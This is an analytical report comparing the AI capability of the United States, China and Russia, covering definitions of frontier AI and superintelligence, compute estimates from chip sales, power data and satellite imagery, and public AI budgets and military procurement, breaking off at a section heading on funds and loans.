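# Advanced AI among the great powers: assessing where the United States, China and Russia stand, and what follows for export controls and strategic stability

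## What is being assessed: capability, and the part governments play in it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as writing software, translating a contract or picking out a vehicle in a photograph. Its most capable products today are general-purpose models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text, code and images that can perform almost any task in those media. The United States and China dominate the field. Segal counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from all of Europe in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations (an American think tank). Russia is a minor producer of models, but a comparison of the great powers has to include it because it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

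How advanced each country's AI is affects whether restricting exports of AI chips achieves anything. It also affects strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first or a need to race for arms. No government publishes a full account of its work on the most capable AI, so analysts have to infer it. They first need to define "capability" and decide what it takes for a government, rather than a company on its soil, to have it.

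### Frontier models, AGI and superintelligence

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The definition is relative, so a model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear.

Lawmakers need a firmer line than that. Some have proposed drawing it by compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that a bill introduced in the US House in September 2026, which is not law, would cover any system whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Such a threshold is easy to apply but only loosely tied to ability, because an inefficient training run can exceed it and still produce a mediocre model, while an efficient one can produce a capable model without reaching it. The sponsors seem to have recognized this problem, since the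 bill would have an official adjust the threshold every year. The Trump administration chose a test of ability instead. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that, under an executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, uses a secret benchmark, or standard test, to decide what counts as a frontier model. Outsiders therefore can't check the US government's list of frontier models.

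Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* uses the usual shorthand, "human-equivalent AI". This doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or whose test. A claim to have reached AGI conveys little until the speaker specifies all three.

Superintelligence is a further, so far hypothetical stage at which an AI surpasses human intelligence across all fields. Its definition also varies. The House bill would require only "most fields", and would also count any AI able to take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. That second test could include a system with narrow but very dangerous skills, which would not be superintelligent in the ordinary sense.

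No public evidence shows that any state possesses superintelligence. Segal writes that many leaders of frontier AI companies expect it within three to five years, provided that "scaling laws" continue to hold. These are observed patterns in which models improve at a predictable rate as developers add data, compute and model size. Other researchers are more sceptical, and Segal says that superintelligence is "not a given". Company leaders also use these forecasts to raise money, which is a reason to discount their dates somewhat. The lack of public evidence doesn't rule out a secret superintelligence, but building one would presumably have required chips, buildings and electricity on a large scale, which are hard to conceal completely.

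### Why "SI" means AI

US government terminology has made this harder to follow since September 2026. On 29 September President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". A week earlier, Croxton (2026) had pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for the defence news site Defense One, that the new name was already a technical term.

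According to the order's preamble, today's systems "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". But the operative definition, in section 3, gives the new term the same meaning that an existing statute gives artificial intelligence (the full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). That statute covers any "machine-based system" that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards goals that people have set, so the executive branch's term "super intelligence" now includes a program that recommends films.

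So a claim to lead in "SI" is a claim about present-day AI. The banner quotation on the official site SI.gov, the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, reads "The United States of America is the Leader in SI". This is an ordinary boast about AI, and a defensible one on the 2024 count of notable models, but anyone who knows the older meaning of "SI" will take it as an announcement of superintelligence. Only the label has changed for the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme. The site describes it as the nation's flagship "SI-for-Science initiative", but when Trump launched it ten months before the renaming, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) called it an effort to use "artificial intelligence (AI)".

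Translation adds to the confusion. *Белый дом*, a Russian-language article on the news site 1news.az, translates the White House's term as *суперинтеллект*, a single word that Russian speakers also use for superintelligence proper. Russian readers are therefore told that the United States leads the world in superintelligence, without the space between the two English words that might have signaled a different meaning.

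The habit is spreading beyond federal paperwork. According to the White House, the United States and China agreed at a summit in late September to call the technology "super intelligence" and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Neither name is evidence that a superintelligence exists or that the government has a project to build one. In November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would soon make the term mandatory, but neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump says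 US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term*). If the commission does mandate the term, it will be just as ambiguous in company filings, which are among the better sources on private AI spending.

The meaning could still change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition that reflects the preamble's larger claims. But only Congress can change the definition in statute, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out.

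### How a developer makes a frontier model

A developer first needs chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. A frontier developer links tens of thousands or more in a data centre. The chips need cooling and electricity, often hundreds of megawatts at a single site. The developer also needs data (web pages, books, code, images, and increasingly text written by other models) and researchers who know how to keep a training run of that size improving the model.

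The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which start as random values. In the first stage of training, the computers feed the model text, have it predict what comes next, measure the error and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of words, for weeks or months. In the second stage, the developer trains the model further on good answers, people's ratings and problems whose solutions a program can check, which teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, which grows with both the size of the model and the amount of data.

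Once a model is trained, each answer it produces uses some compute, so a service with hundreds of millions of users needs enormous numbers of chips to run. The developer can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access, or it can publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone with enough hardware can run and modify.

An outsider gets a very uneven view of all this:

| Ingredient or stage | What an outsider can see | What stays hidden |
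|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers' sales, customs records, company accounts | Smuggled chips, chips that a foreign customer rents, and what any given chip is doing |
| Electricity and buildings | Construction sites, grid connections, cooling equipment, permits | How much of the power goes to AI, and how much of that to training |
| Data | A few licensing deals and lawsuits | Nearly everything else |
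| Researchers | Papers, job moves, university records | Work that employers keep secret |
| Training | Whatever the developer chooses to publish | Methods, failed runs, often the size of the run |
| Running the model | Public services and open weights, which anyone can test | Models that a developer keeps in-house or shares only with its government |

Physical inputs are the easiest to see and know-how is the hardest, but know-how determines how much capability a given stock of chips yields. Segal observes that the strengths and weaknesses of new models are understood mainly by the companies that build them, so a government may be surprised by a breakthrough in its own country.

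Open weights also make capability harder to assess, because a ministry that runs a capable model on its own computers may have downloaded it from abroad rather than built it. Running a model and building the next one are separate capabilities, and only building one requires most of what is in the table.

### Five degrees of state involvement

Companies do most of this work. Their governments can be involved in roughly five ways, from the closest to the loosest.

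1. The state builds models itself. Under the Genesis Mission the US Department of Energy is to link supercomputers and data to generate "scientific foundation models", as ExecutiveGov reported, meaning large models that scientists can adapt to many kinds of research.
2. The state finances models that others build. China has used financial incentives to spur private firms to develop AI, according to Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, in *US, China race to build AI weapons*, a New York Times report that the Indian newspaper Business Standard carried in April 2026.
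3. The state directs private firms. Over the past decade China has developed a plan of "military-civil fusion", which speeds civilian technologies such as AI to its armed forces.
4. The state buys what firms sell. The US military used Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, to support its operations in Iran.
5. The state regulates and protects firms. The order of June 2026 gives the US government a look at powerful new models for up to 30 days before their release, as GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models* summarises it, and the Federal Register (2026) text also commits the government to guarding American intellectual property against theft by adversaries.

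Ask which governments are building frontier AI, and the answer depends on where in this list one stops. If building means that government employees train the model, the public record offers no clear case. The Genesis Mission aims at models for science, and general-purpose frontier models come from companies. (A state-owned company that trains models falls between building and financing, and whether to count it is a matter of choice.)

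If financing is enough, the United States and China both qualify, but so does nearly every country with a research budget. The amounts are therefore more informative. Segal puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, and private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. The ratio of about 33 to 1 is only a rough indication, because the figures cover different periods and kinds of spending, and the first omits the military. It is still large enough to show that private investors pay for most of the work in the United States.

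The answer changes again if the test is whether a government directs its AI companies. China has the stronger case on paper, but a plan doesn't establish how far companies comply with it. The American case is less clear. In late 2025 and early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, in what Segal calls an apparent bid to punish it. The armed forces were using Claude at the time, so the Pentagon was a customer trying to direct its supplier, and it is hard to say how far it succeeded. Under the loosest definition on the list, buying or regulating AI is enough, so almost every government would count and the question would no longer be useful.

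A sensible definition of "state programme" is AI development that a government runs, pays for or directs. It excludes private work that the government only buys, regulates or protects. The definition also separates a country's AI capability from its government's own programme, which headlines tend to merge. The United States, for example, can lead the world in frontier models while its government owns none of them.

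### Documented, estimated, claimed

Statements about national AI capability come in three grades. A statement is documented if anyone can check it against a public text, a published model or a physical object, as with the definition in section 3 of the renaming order. A statement is estimated if somebody has worked it out from partial information. One example is Segal's figure that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China 15 percent. Its accuracy is limited by the analysts' knowledge of who owns which chips, and it is well over a year old, which is a long time in this field. A statement is claimed if its truth rests on the word of someone whom outsiders can't check.

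This report grades each statement separately, rather than grading its source. For example, Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. It is documented that he made the accusation, but based on the memo alone, the thefts themselves are only claimed.

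The New York Times report on AI weapons contains all three grades. Frenkel and colleagues conclude that it is unclear which nation is furthest ahead, because governments classify the relevant budgets and many of the programmes are still in research and development. The report also gives a fair picture of how intelligence services work with little information. American, Chinese and Russian operatives watch one another's factory lines, military displays and weapons deals, and infer the rest.

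At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China showed several models of drone that could fly autonomously alongside fighter jets. Pentagon officials concluded from the display that the American programme was behind, and pressed domestic companies to speed up. In March 2026 Anduril, a Californian defence start-up, began making self-flying drones in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule.

The aircraft were shown publicly, so their existence is documented. How well they fly without a pilot is not documented, because a parade shows the airframe but not the software, and the host chooses what to display. Three unnamed officials judged that the United States lagged. They may well be right, but their colleagues were pushing industry to hurry and could use a rival's lead to support that push. Two unnamed officials said that China and Russia are experimenting with letting AI make battlefield decisions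 on its own, which is also a claim.

Even the spending figures are less reliable than they look. The Pentagon's request for more than $13 billion for autonomous systems is documented, but its total spending over the years is hard to trace because the funds are scattered across many programmes. "Some researchers" put China's spending at a comparable level, but with no method given, their estimate is little better than an assertion.

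The AI on parade may also have little in common with a frontier model that fills a data centre, because a drone that escorts a fighter jet has to carry its software on board or keep a link to it in combat. A country could be ahead in one kind of AI and years behind in the other.

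## Estimating a country's computing power

Analysts who want to know how capable a country's AI could be usually start with its compute, because the chips, buildings and electricity needed for a frontier model all leave records. They count chips, infer compute from electricity data, or identify individual data centres in satellite images and permits. These methods have different sources of error, so an estimate is more credible when two of them independently produce the same figure.

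### From a stock of chips to a training run

Countries own many kinds of AI chip, so analysts need a common unit to add them up. They usually use the H100-equivalent, named after a chip from the American company Nvidia. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose figures underlie many comparisons of national compute, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. (Operations on numbers stored in fewer bits are faster but less precise.) Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

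The unit measures only arithmetic, not memory or the links between chips, which matter a good deal when a model is running. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

To find out what a stock of chips could train, analysts use a simple formula:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

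A training run on 100,000 H100s for 90 days would use about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers and about half that with 16-bit numbers, which developers have commonly used for training. Chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or other chips, so this estimate assumes that they achieve 40 percent of their 16-bit peak. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million.

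The largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated as of September 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The imaginary cluster would need about 145 days to match it, and about three days to pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the House bill on superintelligence.

The result depends heavily on the share of peak performance the chips achieve and the numerical precision used in training, the two inputs outsiders know least about. If the chips achieve 30 percent of their peak, the run shrinks to 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer trains with 8-bit numbers at the original 40 percent, it grows to 6.2 × 10²⁶. Because the same chips running for the same 90 days can yield totals that differ nearly threefold, such estimates are useful for finding the order of magnitude but not for ranking close competitors.

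### Counting chips

A handful of companies design nearly all of the world's AI chips, which makes counting the chips feasible. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) covers the main AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. Epoch AI divides the revenue a company reports from AI chips by an estimated price per chip, converts the result into H100-equivalents and adds up the quarters. Company statements and press reports of large purchases then help to divide the total among buyers. Because many of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different plausible values and publishes the median with a range around it.

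Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Such a figure goes out of date quickly because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months.

Estimates based on chip sales count some chips before they are in use. Nvidia and its competitors record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, who may only assemble servers, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data centre. The estimates also leave out smaller manufacturers. Both errors are modest for the world as a whole, but they matter more for a country whose firms buy late or buy from untracked manufacturers.

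Estimating a national total also requires knowing where the chips went. Epoch AI uses customs records for this and adds domestic production, because a chip that a Chinese factory sells to a Chinese data centre never crosses a border. The main source of error in this step is diversion, in which a chip reaches a country other than the one in its paperwork. Diversion can show up as a mismatch between two countries' records of the same trade. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because customs offices can classify the same shipment differently.

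Epoch AI similarly checks its smuggling estimate by comparing two separate estimates. Smugglers have to divert every chip from legitimate trade and then sell it inside China, so Epoch estimates both flows. The two ranges overlap substantially. The median estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a national total of roughly two million.

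An official Chinese figure provides a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports that a Chinese industry conference put the country's AI compute at 788 exaFLOPS by June 2025, and that the market researcher IDC projected 1,037 by the end of that year. (An exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second, here with 16-bit numbers.) Dividing by the H100's 16-bit peak gives about 0.8 million H100-equivalents in June and a little over a million in December. Epoch AI's total would be about 1.3 million without smuggled chips, which their owners have an obvious reason to leave out of official statistics. The two estimates are reasonably close given how differently they were compiled.

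### Working back from electricity

Electricity is harder to smuggle than chips, so analysts can use it to estimate computing power. They start with the power available to a data centre or a whole country, based on grid connections, utility records or company announcements. They subtract the power used for other kinds of computing, and for cooling and other overheads, then divide the rest by the power each chip needs. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that an AI data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so each needs about 1.4 kilowatts in all, and a site drawing 100 megawatts (MW) could run about 70,000 of them.

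The weak point of an estimate based on power supply is its assumption about which chips use the power. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as China's. A Chinese data centre would then have only 40 percent of the compute of an American one with the same power supply, so a comparison in watts overstates China's computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate that China has about 11 percent of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts (GW). Its share of actual computing capacity is presumably lower.

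An analyst can catch the error by comparing the power-based estimate with chip sales. If a country's power supply implies several times more AI chips than it could have made or bought, most of the electricity must be going to something else.

### Reading a data centre from above

Satellite images allow a more direct check on individual sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses them to examine a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres.

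The analysts first had to work out which buildings were for AI. The campus has three zones, and they left out the northern one because it lacks the dense cooling equipment that AI chips require. In the other two, they counted and measured the cooling units to calculate how much heat the units can remove. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so this also gives the power a building can use. The estimate for four buildings was up to 286 MW of IT power, meaning power for the computers themselves.

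Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the directory entry for the site, identifies working buildings by their spinning fans, the water vapour above their cooling towers and the cars parked outside. Spinning fans leave coloured smears in a satellite image because the camera records each colour at a slightly different moment. By August 2026, three of the four buildings seemed to be running. Around 23 September, a local government announced that the fourth had completed its acceptance filing, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers.

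About 76 percent of racks are reportedly occupied in the Horinger New Area, the wider development zone that contains the campus. After adjusting for this, Epoch AI estimated the power capacity in use at the three working buildings at 170 MW. It then inferred which chips they hold from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay before installation. It estimated that there are about 105,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, each with about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, and 8,000 chips of an older model, for a total of about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

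The largest uncertainty is how much computing equipment a building holds, because satellite images show the cooling but not the racks. An owner that has built for growth, or can't get enough chips, will have more cooling than it needs, so an estimate based on cooling will be too high. Other equipment can reveal this error if its capacity implies a different size. At Horinger, the electrical substation can supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW, as Xataka reports, so the estimate of 286 MW for the four buildings is plausible. Neither figure is enough to confirm how many chips Huawei has installed.

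On paper, the Horinger campus alone has enough compute to repeat the largest known American training run of 2025, that of Grok 4. By the training formula, all 81,000 H100-equivalents working on a single run at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak would need about six months to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that went into Grok 4. In practice, a single run would be harder because Huawei serves many customers from Horinger and the chips sit in separate buildings in two zones.

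The American yardstick has moved a long way since then. Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee, is the world's largest AI data centre, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Horinger at just 7 percent of its computing capacity. That implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated the site's IT power at about 946 MW, so Horinger has 18 percent of the power but only 7 percent of the compute. Per megawatt it does about 40 percent as much, in line with SemiAnalysis's estimate of the gap between the chips. (The agreement is less impressive than it looks if both calculations rest on the same published chip specifications.)

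Adding up the computing power of known sites gives a minimum for a country, because analysts find only some of the sites. Epoch AI's directory still covers a minority of the world's AI compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese clusters in Epoch AI's data as a lower bound because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

### What the gigawatt totals measure

In November 2026, press reports compared the three countries by the total capacity of their data centres. Notizie.it, an Italian news site, gave 50.4 GW for the United States, 30.9 GW for China and 1.8 GW for Russia.

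Estimates of Russia's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of two depending on which sites they count. TASS's *Datacenters’ installed capacity to grow to 4.3 GW* reported the figure of about 1.8 GW in June 2026. It came from an article by Alexander Novak, a Russian deputy prime minister, who applied it to data centres "designed for performing useful computations". Kommersant's *ЦОД в России* (2026) reports that the property consultancy NF Group also estimated about 1.8 GW for the start of 2026, counting commercial, corporate and government sites. A rival consultancy, IPG.Estate, had put the total at 3.6 GW a year earlier because it included sites that mine cryptocurrency.

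Notizie.it names no source for the American and Chinese figures, and they don't match two other estimates. McKinsey's *Colocation data centers* gives 36.0 GW for the United States and 20.0 GW for China in 2025, but counts only hyperscalers (the companies with the largest cloud and internet businesses) and colocation sites, whose owners rent space to other firms. The International Data Center Authority's *Global Data Center Report* (2026) gives 29.2 GW and 8.5 GW, but these figures measure electricity consumption.

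| Source | What it measures | United States | China | US figure as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notizie.it | Total data-centre capacity | 50.4 GW | 30.9 GW | 1.6 |
| McKinsey | Hyperscaler and colocation capacity, 2025 | 36.0 GW | 20.0 GW | 1.8 |
| IDCA | Electricity consumed | 29.2 GW | 8.5 GW | 3.4 |

Consumption and capacity are easy to confuse. Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report* describes the IDCA's world total of 67.7 GW as capacity, although the IDCA's national figures are for consumption. Capacity is much larger than average consumption because operators build for peak demand and future customers. According to International Energy Agency figures reproduced in Electronics360 (2025), the world had 114 GW of installed capacity in 2025 and consumed about 485 terawatt-hours a year, an average draw of 55 GW, or roughly half the capacity. The American figure of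 50.4 GW would be 44 percent of the agency's world capacity, close to the 43 percent of world consumption that the IDCA gives the United States. The press figures are therefore believable as totals of installed capacity, although their origin remains unclear.

None of them measures AI. Most data centres store files, process payments, stream video and run company software. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that the world had 15 million H100-equivalents, which needed just over 10 GW of power. Even doubled to allow for cooling and other overheads, that is less than a fifth of the 114 GW.

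Estimating a country's AI chips from its data-centre power capacity can give a figure that is far too high, as it does for China. Horinger estimates about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. At that rate, China's 30.9 GW would imply nearly 15 million H100-equivalents, compared with the roughly two million that chip counts suggest. China has plenty of electricity and many data centres, but few of those data centres hold large numbers of AI chips.

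### The United States, China and Russia compared

The best recent figures on where AI compute is located come from Epoch AI's October 2026 count, which is based on customs data. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips that China makes itself. This ratio of about seven to one is far higher than any in the table of gigawatts.

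Segal's older figures of 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China match Epoch AI's count of computing clusters in May 2025. The newer figure of 10 percent does not show that China's share fell, because it comes from trade and production records, while the older one comes from a list of known clusters. Smuggling alone could account for the difference. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute and the trade records miss them, China's true share is nearer 15 percent. The United States would then still lead by about five to one.

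Russia shares what remains with Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and everyone else. Its position is clear enough without a chip count, because Colossus 2 alone has more than half as much power as all the data centres in Novak's total, which serve every purpose from banking to search engines. If Russia emptied those buildings and filled them with H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each, it would have room for about 1.3 million, slightly more than Colossus 2 holds now. Its real stock must be a small fraction of that. The sites that Ukrainian drones struck in October 2026 had accounted for about 11 percent of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

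NewsInfo reports that Dmitry Alimov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, has complained that 90 percent of AI capacity lies in the United States and China. That equals their combined 2025 shares, although the site doesn't give a source for his figure.

Some published rankings are much worse than these estimates. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Stanford HAI's figure for the whole world. The ranking draws on Epoch AI's list of clusters, which includes planned ones, and its compilers most likely counted those along with the existing ones.

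### Where chips are, who owns them and who uses them

An American company might own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese developer. A count by location assigns the chips to Malaysia, a count by owner assigns them to the United States, and a count by user assigns them to China, because the resulting model is Chinese. All three counts are correct, but headlines about "China's compute" or "America's compute" rarely make clear which one is used.

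American hyperscalers often build abroad, so the 72 percent understates what American companies control. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies keep most of their own chips at home but can rent more overseas, so neither China's location share nor its ownership share captures all the compute they use. How much they rent is unknown. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't find out how China uses compute without something like a "Know Your Customer" rule, which would require cloud companies to verify who is renting from them.

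Ownership is also a poor guide to which developers have compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, so they barely appear in a list of owners. Much of the hardware is never used to train frontier models. Google and Meta, for example, use large numbers of chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier laboratories. The American total is therefore better understood as the compute that the country's developers could pay to use than as the amount used for its best models.

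Governments own a small and shrinking share of computing power, although nobody has measured it precisely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) provides the best baseline and sorts the clusters it could identify by type of owner. Companies held about 40 percent of their total performance in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025, leaving roughly a fifth for governments, universities and mixed ownership together.

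The newer ownership data give only an upper limit on the share owned by governments outside China. If the five American hyperscalers own 71 percent and Chinese buyers about 11 percent, less than a fifth remains for smaller cloud companies, AI developers with their own chips, such as xAI, private firms around the world, and every government outside China. Those governments therefore probably own only a few percent of the total. Secret purchases could raise the figure somewhat, but large ones would have to come out of the same sales.

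The Chinese government's share of the country's computing power is harder to estimate because no published figure separates it from the rest. Epoch AI puts all buyers based in mainland China into one category and warns that this "does not mean Chinese government ownership". Tao describes a government-led expansion of computing centres across the regions, so the state's share is probably higher than in the United States.

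Even a precise figure for ownership wouldn't show who controls the computing power. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compare where companies in the AI supply chain have their headquarters with where production takes place, and note that neither alone establishes government control. At Horinger, for example, Huawei owns the chips, but the campus is part of "East Data West Computing", a state plan for moving computing to China's energy-rich west. A count by owner classifies the campus as private, although the state helped decide its location.

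## Following the money when budgets are secret

Spending records can help show who paid for a country's chips, which ownership alone doesn't establish. A government that runs, finances or directs AI work has to pay for it somehow. It can use its budget, contracts, investment funds, state banks, cheap electricity, tax breaks or state-owned companies, and it can classify some of the spending. Each channel leaves different records, and the same money often appears in two or three of them, so a simple total can count some money twice and miss other money entirely.

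### Budget lines

A published budget is the obvious place to start. When analysts misread one, it is usually because they looked at the wrong line or mistook planned spending for actual spending.

Russia's AI spending is easy to overstate. *Великобритания врывается в ИИ-гонку* (2026), an article on the Russian state-owned site Ukraina.ru, puts the federal budget for the national project "Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State" at about $11 billion for 2025 to 2030. The federal AI project within it has only 71 billion roubles, or about $750 million, over the same period. Counting the whole national project as AI spending overstates the figure nearly fifteenfold.

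Official documents support only part of this. The Russian government's guide to the 2025–27 federal budget, *Бюджет для граждан* ("Budget for Citizens"), lists the parent national project. Ukraina.ru cites no document for the 71 billion roubles, so that figure is plausible but unverified. Russian budget laws cover three years at a time, so part of any total to 2030 is still a plan.

Plans can also mix public and private money. Daryo's *Russia allocates $1.6bn for AI development by 2030* (2024) reported a programme of nearly 146 billion roubles, of which the federal budget was to supply slightly over 33 billion and outside investors the rest. Governments also don't always spend what they plan. According to finance ministry figures in Business Magazine's *84.7% of the Planned Volume Expended on National Projects* (2025), Russia had spent 84.7 percent of the year's planned federal money for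 national projects by 1 December.

Regional budgets complicate the total further. Ilya Nachvin reports in *Realnoe Vremya* that Tatarstan, a Russian republic, will put 5 billion roubles into its AI programme between 2026 and 2030. This should be added to the federal figure only if the republic raises the money itself, because money transferred from Moscow would already be counted there.

The United States publishes far more detail, but not in one place. Stanford HAI therefore searched federal award records and counted the money that agencies obligated, or legally committed to pay, after AI first appeared in an award. The total for 2024 was about $5.9 billion. Grants made up $5.05 billion, and the rest was contracts and "other transaction agreements", flexible deals that agencies often use for prototypes. The Energy Department supplied $310 million of the grant money, or about 6 percent. The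 Pentagon accounted for about $600 million of the contracts and agreements.

Both departments probably spend a good deal more on AI than their award records show. Those records leave out salaries and computers that an agency pays for directly, and the Energy Department does much of its research in its own national laboratories. The Pentagon's request of more than $13 billion for autonomous systems is many times larger than its AI awards, but a drone programme also pays for airframes, engines and fuel. Neither figure, though correct, measures the Pentagon's AI budget.

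### Procurement notices

Contracts show what officials bought and from whom, but a contract's value can be measured in more than one way. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* found that US agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under federal AI contracts in 2026, up from $675 million in 2024 (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026). The contracts' potential value was $91.8 billion, nearly thirteen times as much, but the government would pay that only if it took up every option and placed every order the contracts allow. Pentagon contracts made up 98.9 percent of the potential value.

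Potential value can also jump while actual spending rises much less. In an earlier count by Brookings, an American think tank, the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in a year, while the number of contracts rose from 254 to 657. The total in PYMNTS's *US Military Expands AI Investment With $800 Million in Contracts* has the same weakness because it adds up four contracts, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth "up to" $200 million each.

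The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also publishes some of its purchases. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The researchers, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), first searched the notices for Chinese keywords such as "machine learning" and "swarm". They then sorted the results with both a longer list of keywords and an OpenAI language model, and a person decided whenever the two disagreed.

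Of these notices, 2,090 gave a contract value, totalling $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 per contract. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations. State-owned enterprises and defence-linked research institutes dominated the top of the list of winners, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations with two or more contracts were firms that reported no state ownership. An analyst who followed only the big arms conglomerates would miss most of the suppliers.

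The total of $535.5 million certainly understates what the PLA buys. It excludes classified contracts, a batch of notices missing from January to April 2023, and the 27 percent of notices that gave no price. McFaul and colleagues also point out that a firm that wins a small public contract may gain access to larger ones that the military never advertises. However, their definition of AI is broad enough to include virtual-reality platforms and smart manufacturing. The trend is more reliable than the total if one compares the same months of each year. From May to December, the number of notices rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, and their value rose by 12.5 percent.

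*China's Military AI Wish List*, a related CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined thousands of requests for proposals (invitations for companies to bid) from the same two years and found that the PLA wanted AI for every domain of warfare. Requests are good evidence of what a military wants, but many awards begin as requests, so adding requests and awards together would count some purchases twice.

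A contract's price is also a poor guide to the capability it buys. Private firms have won most of the PLA's contracts for tools based on DeepSeek, a Chinese family of open-weight models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Because the weights are free to download, these contracts mainly pay for installing and adapting the models. DeepSeek paid to train them, so that cost doesn't appear in the military's accounts.

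### Funds, loans and discounts

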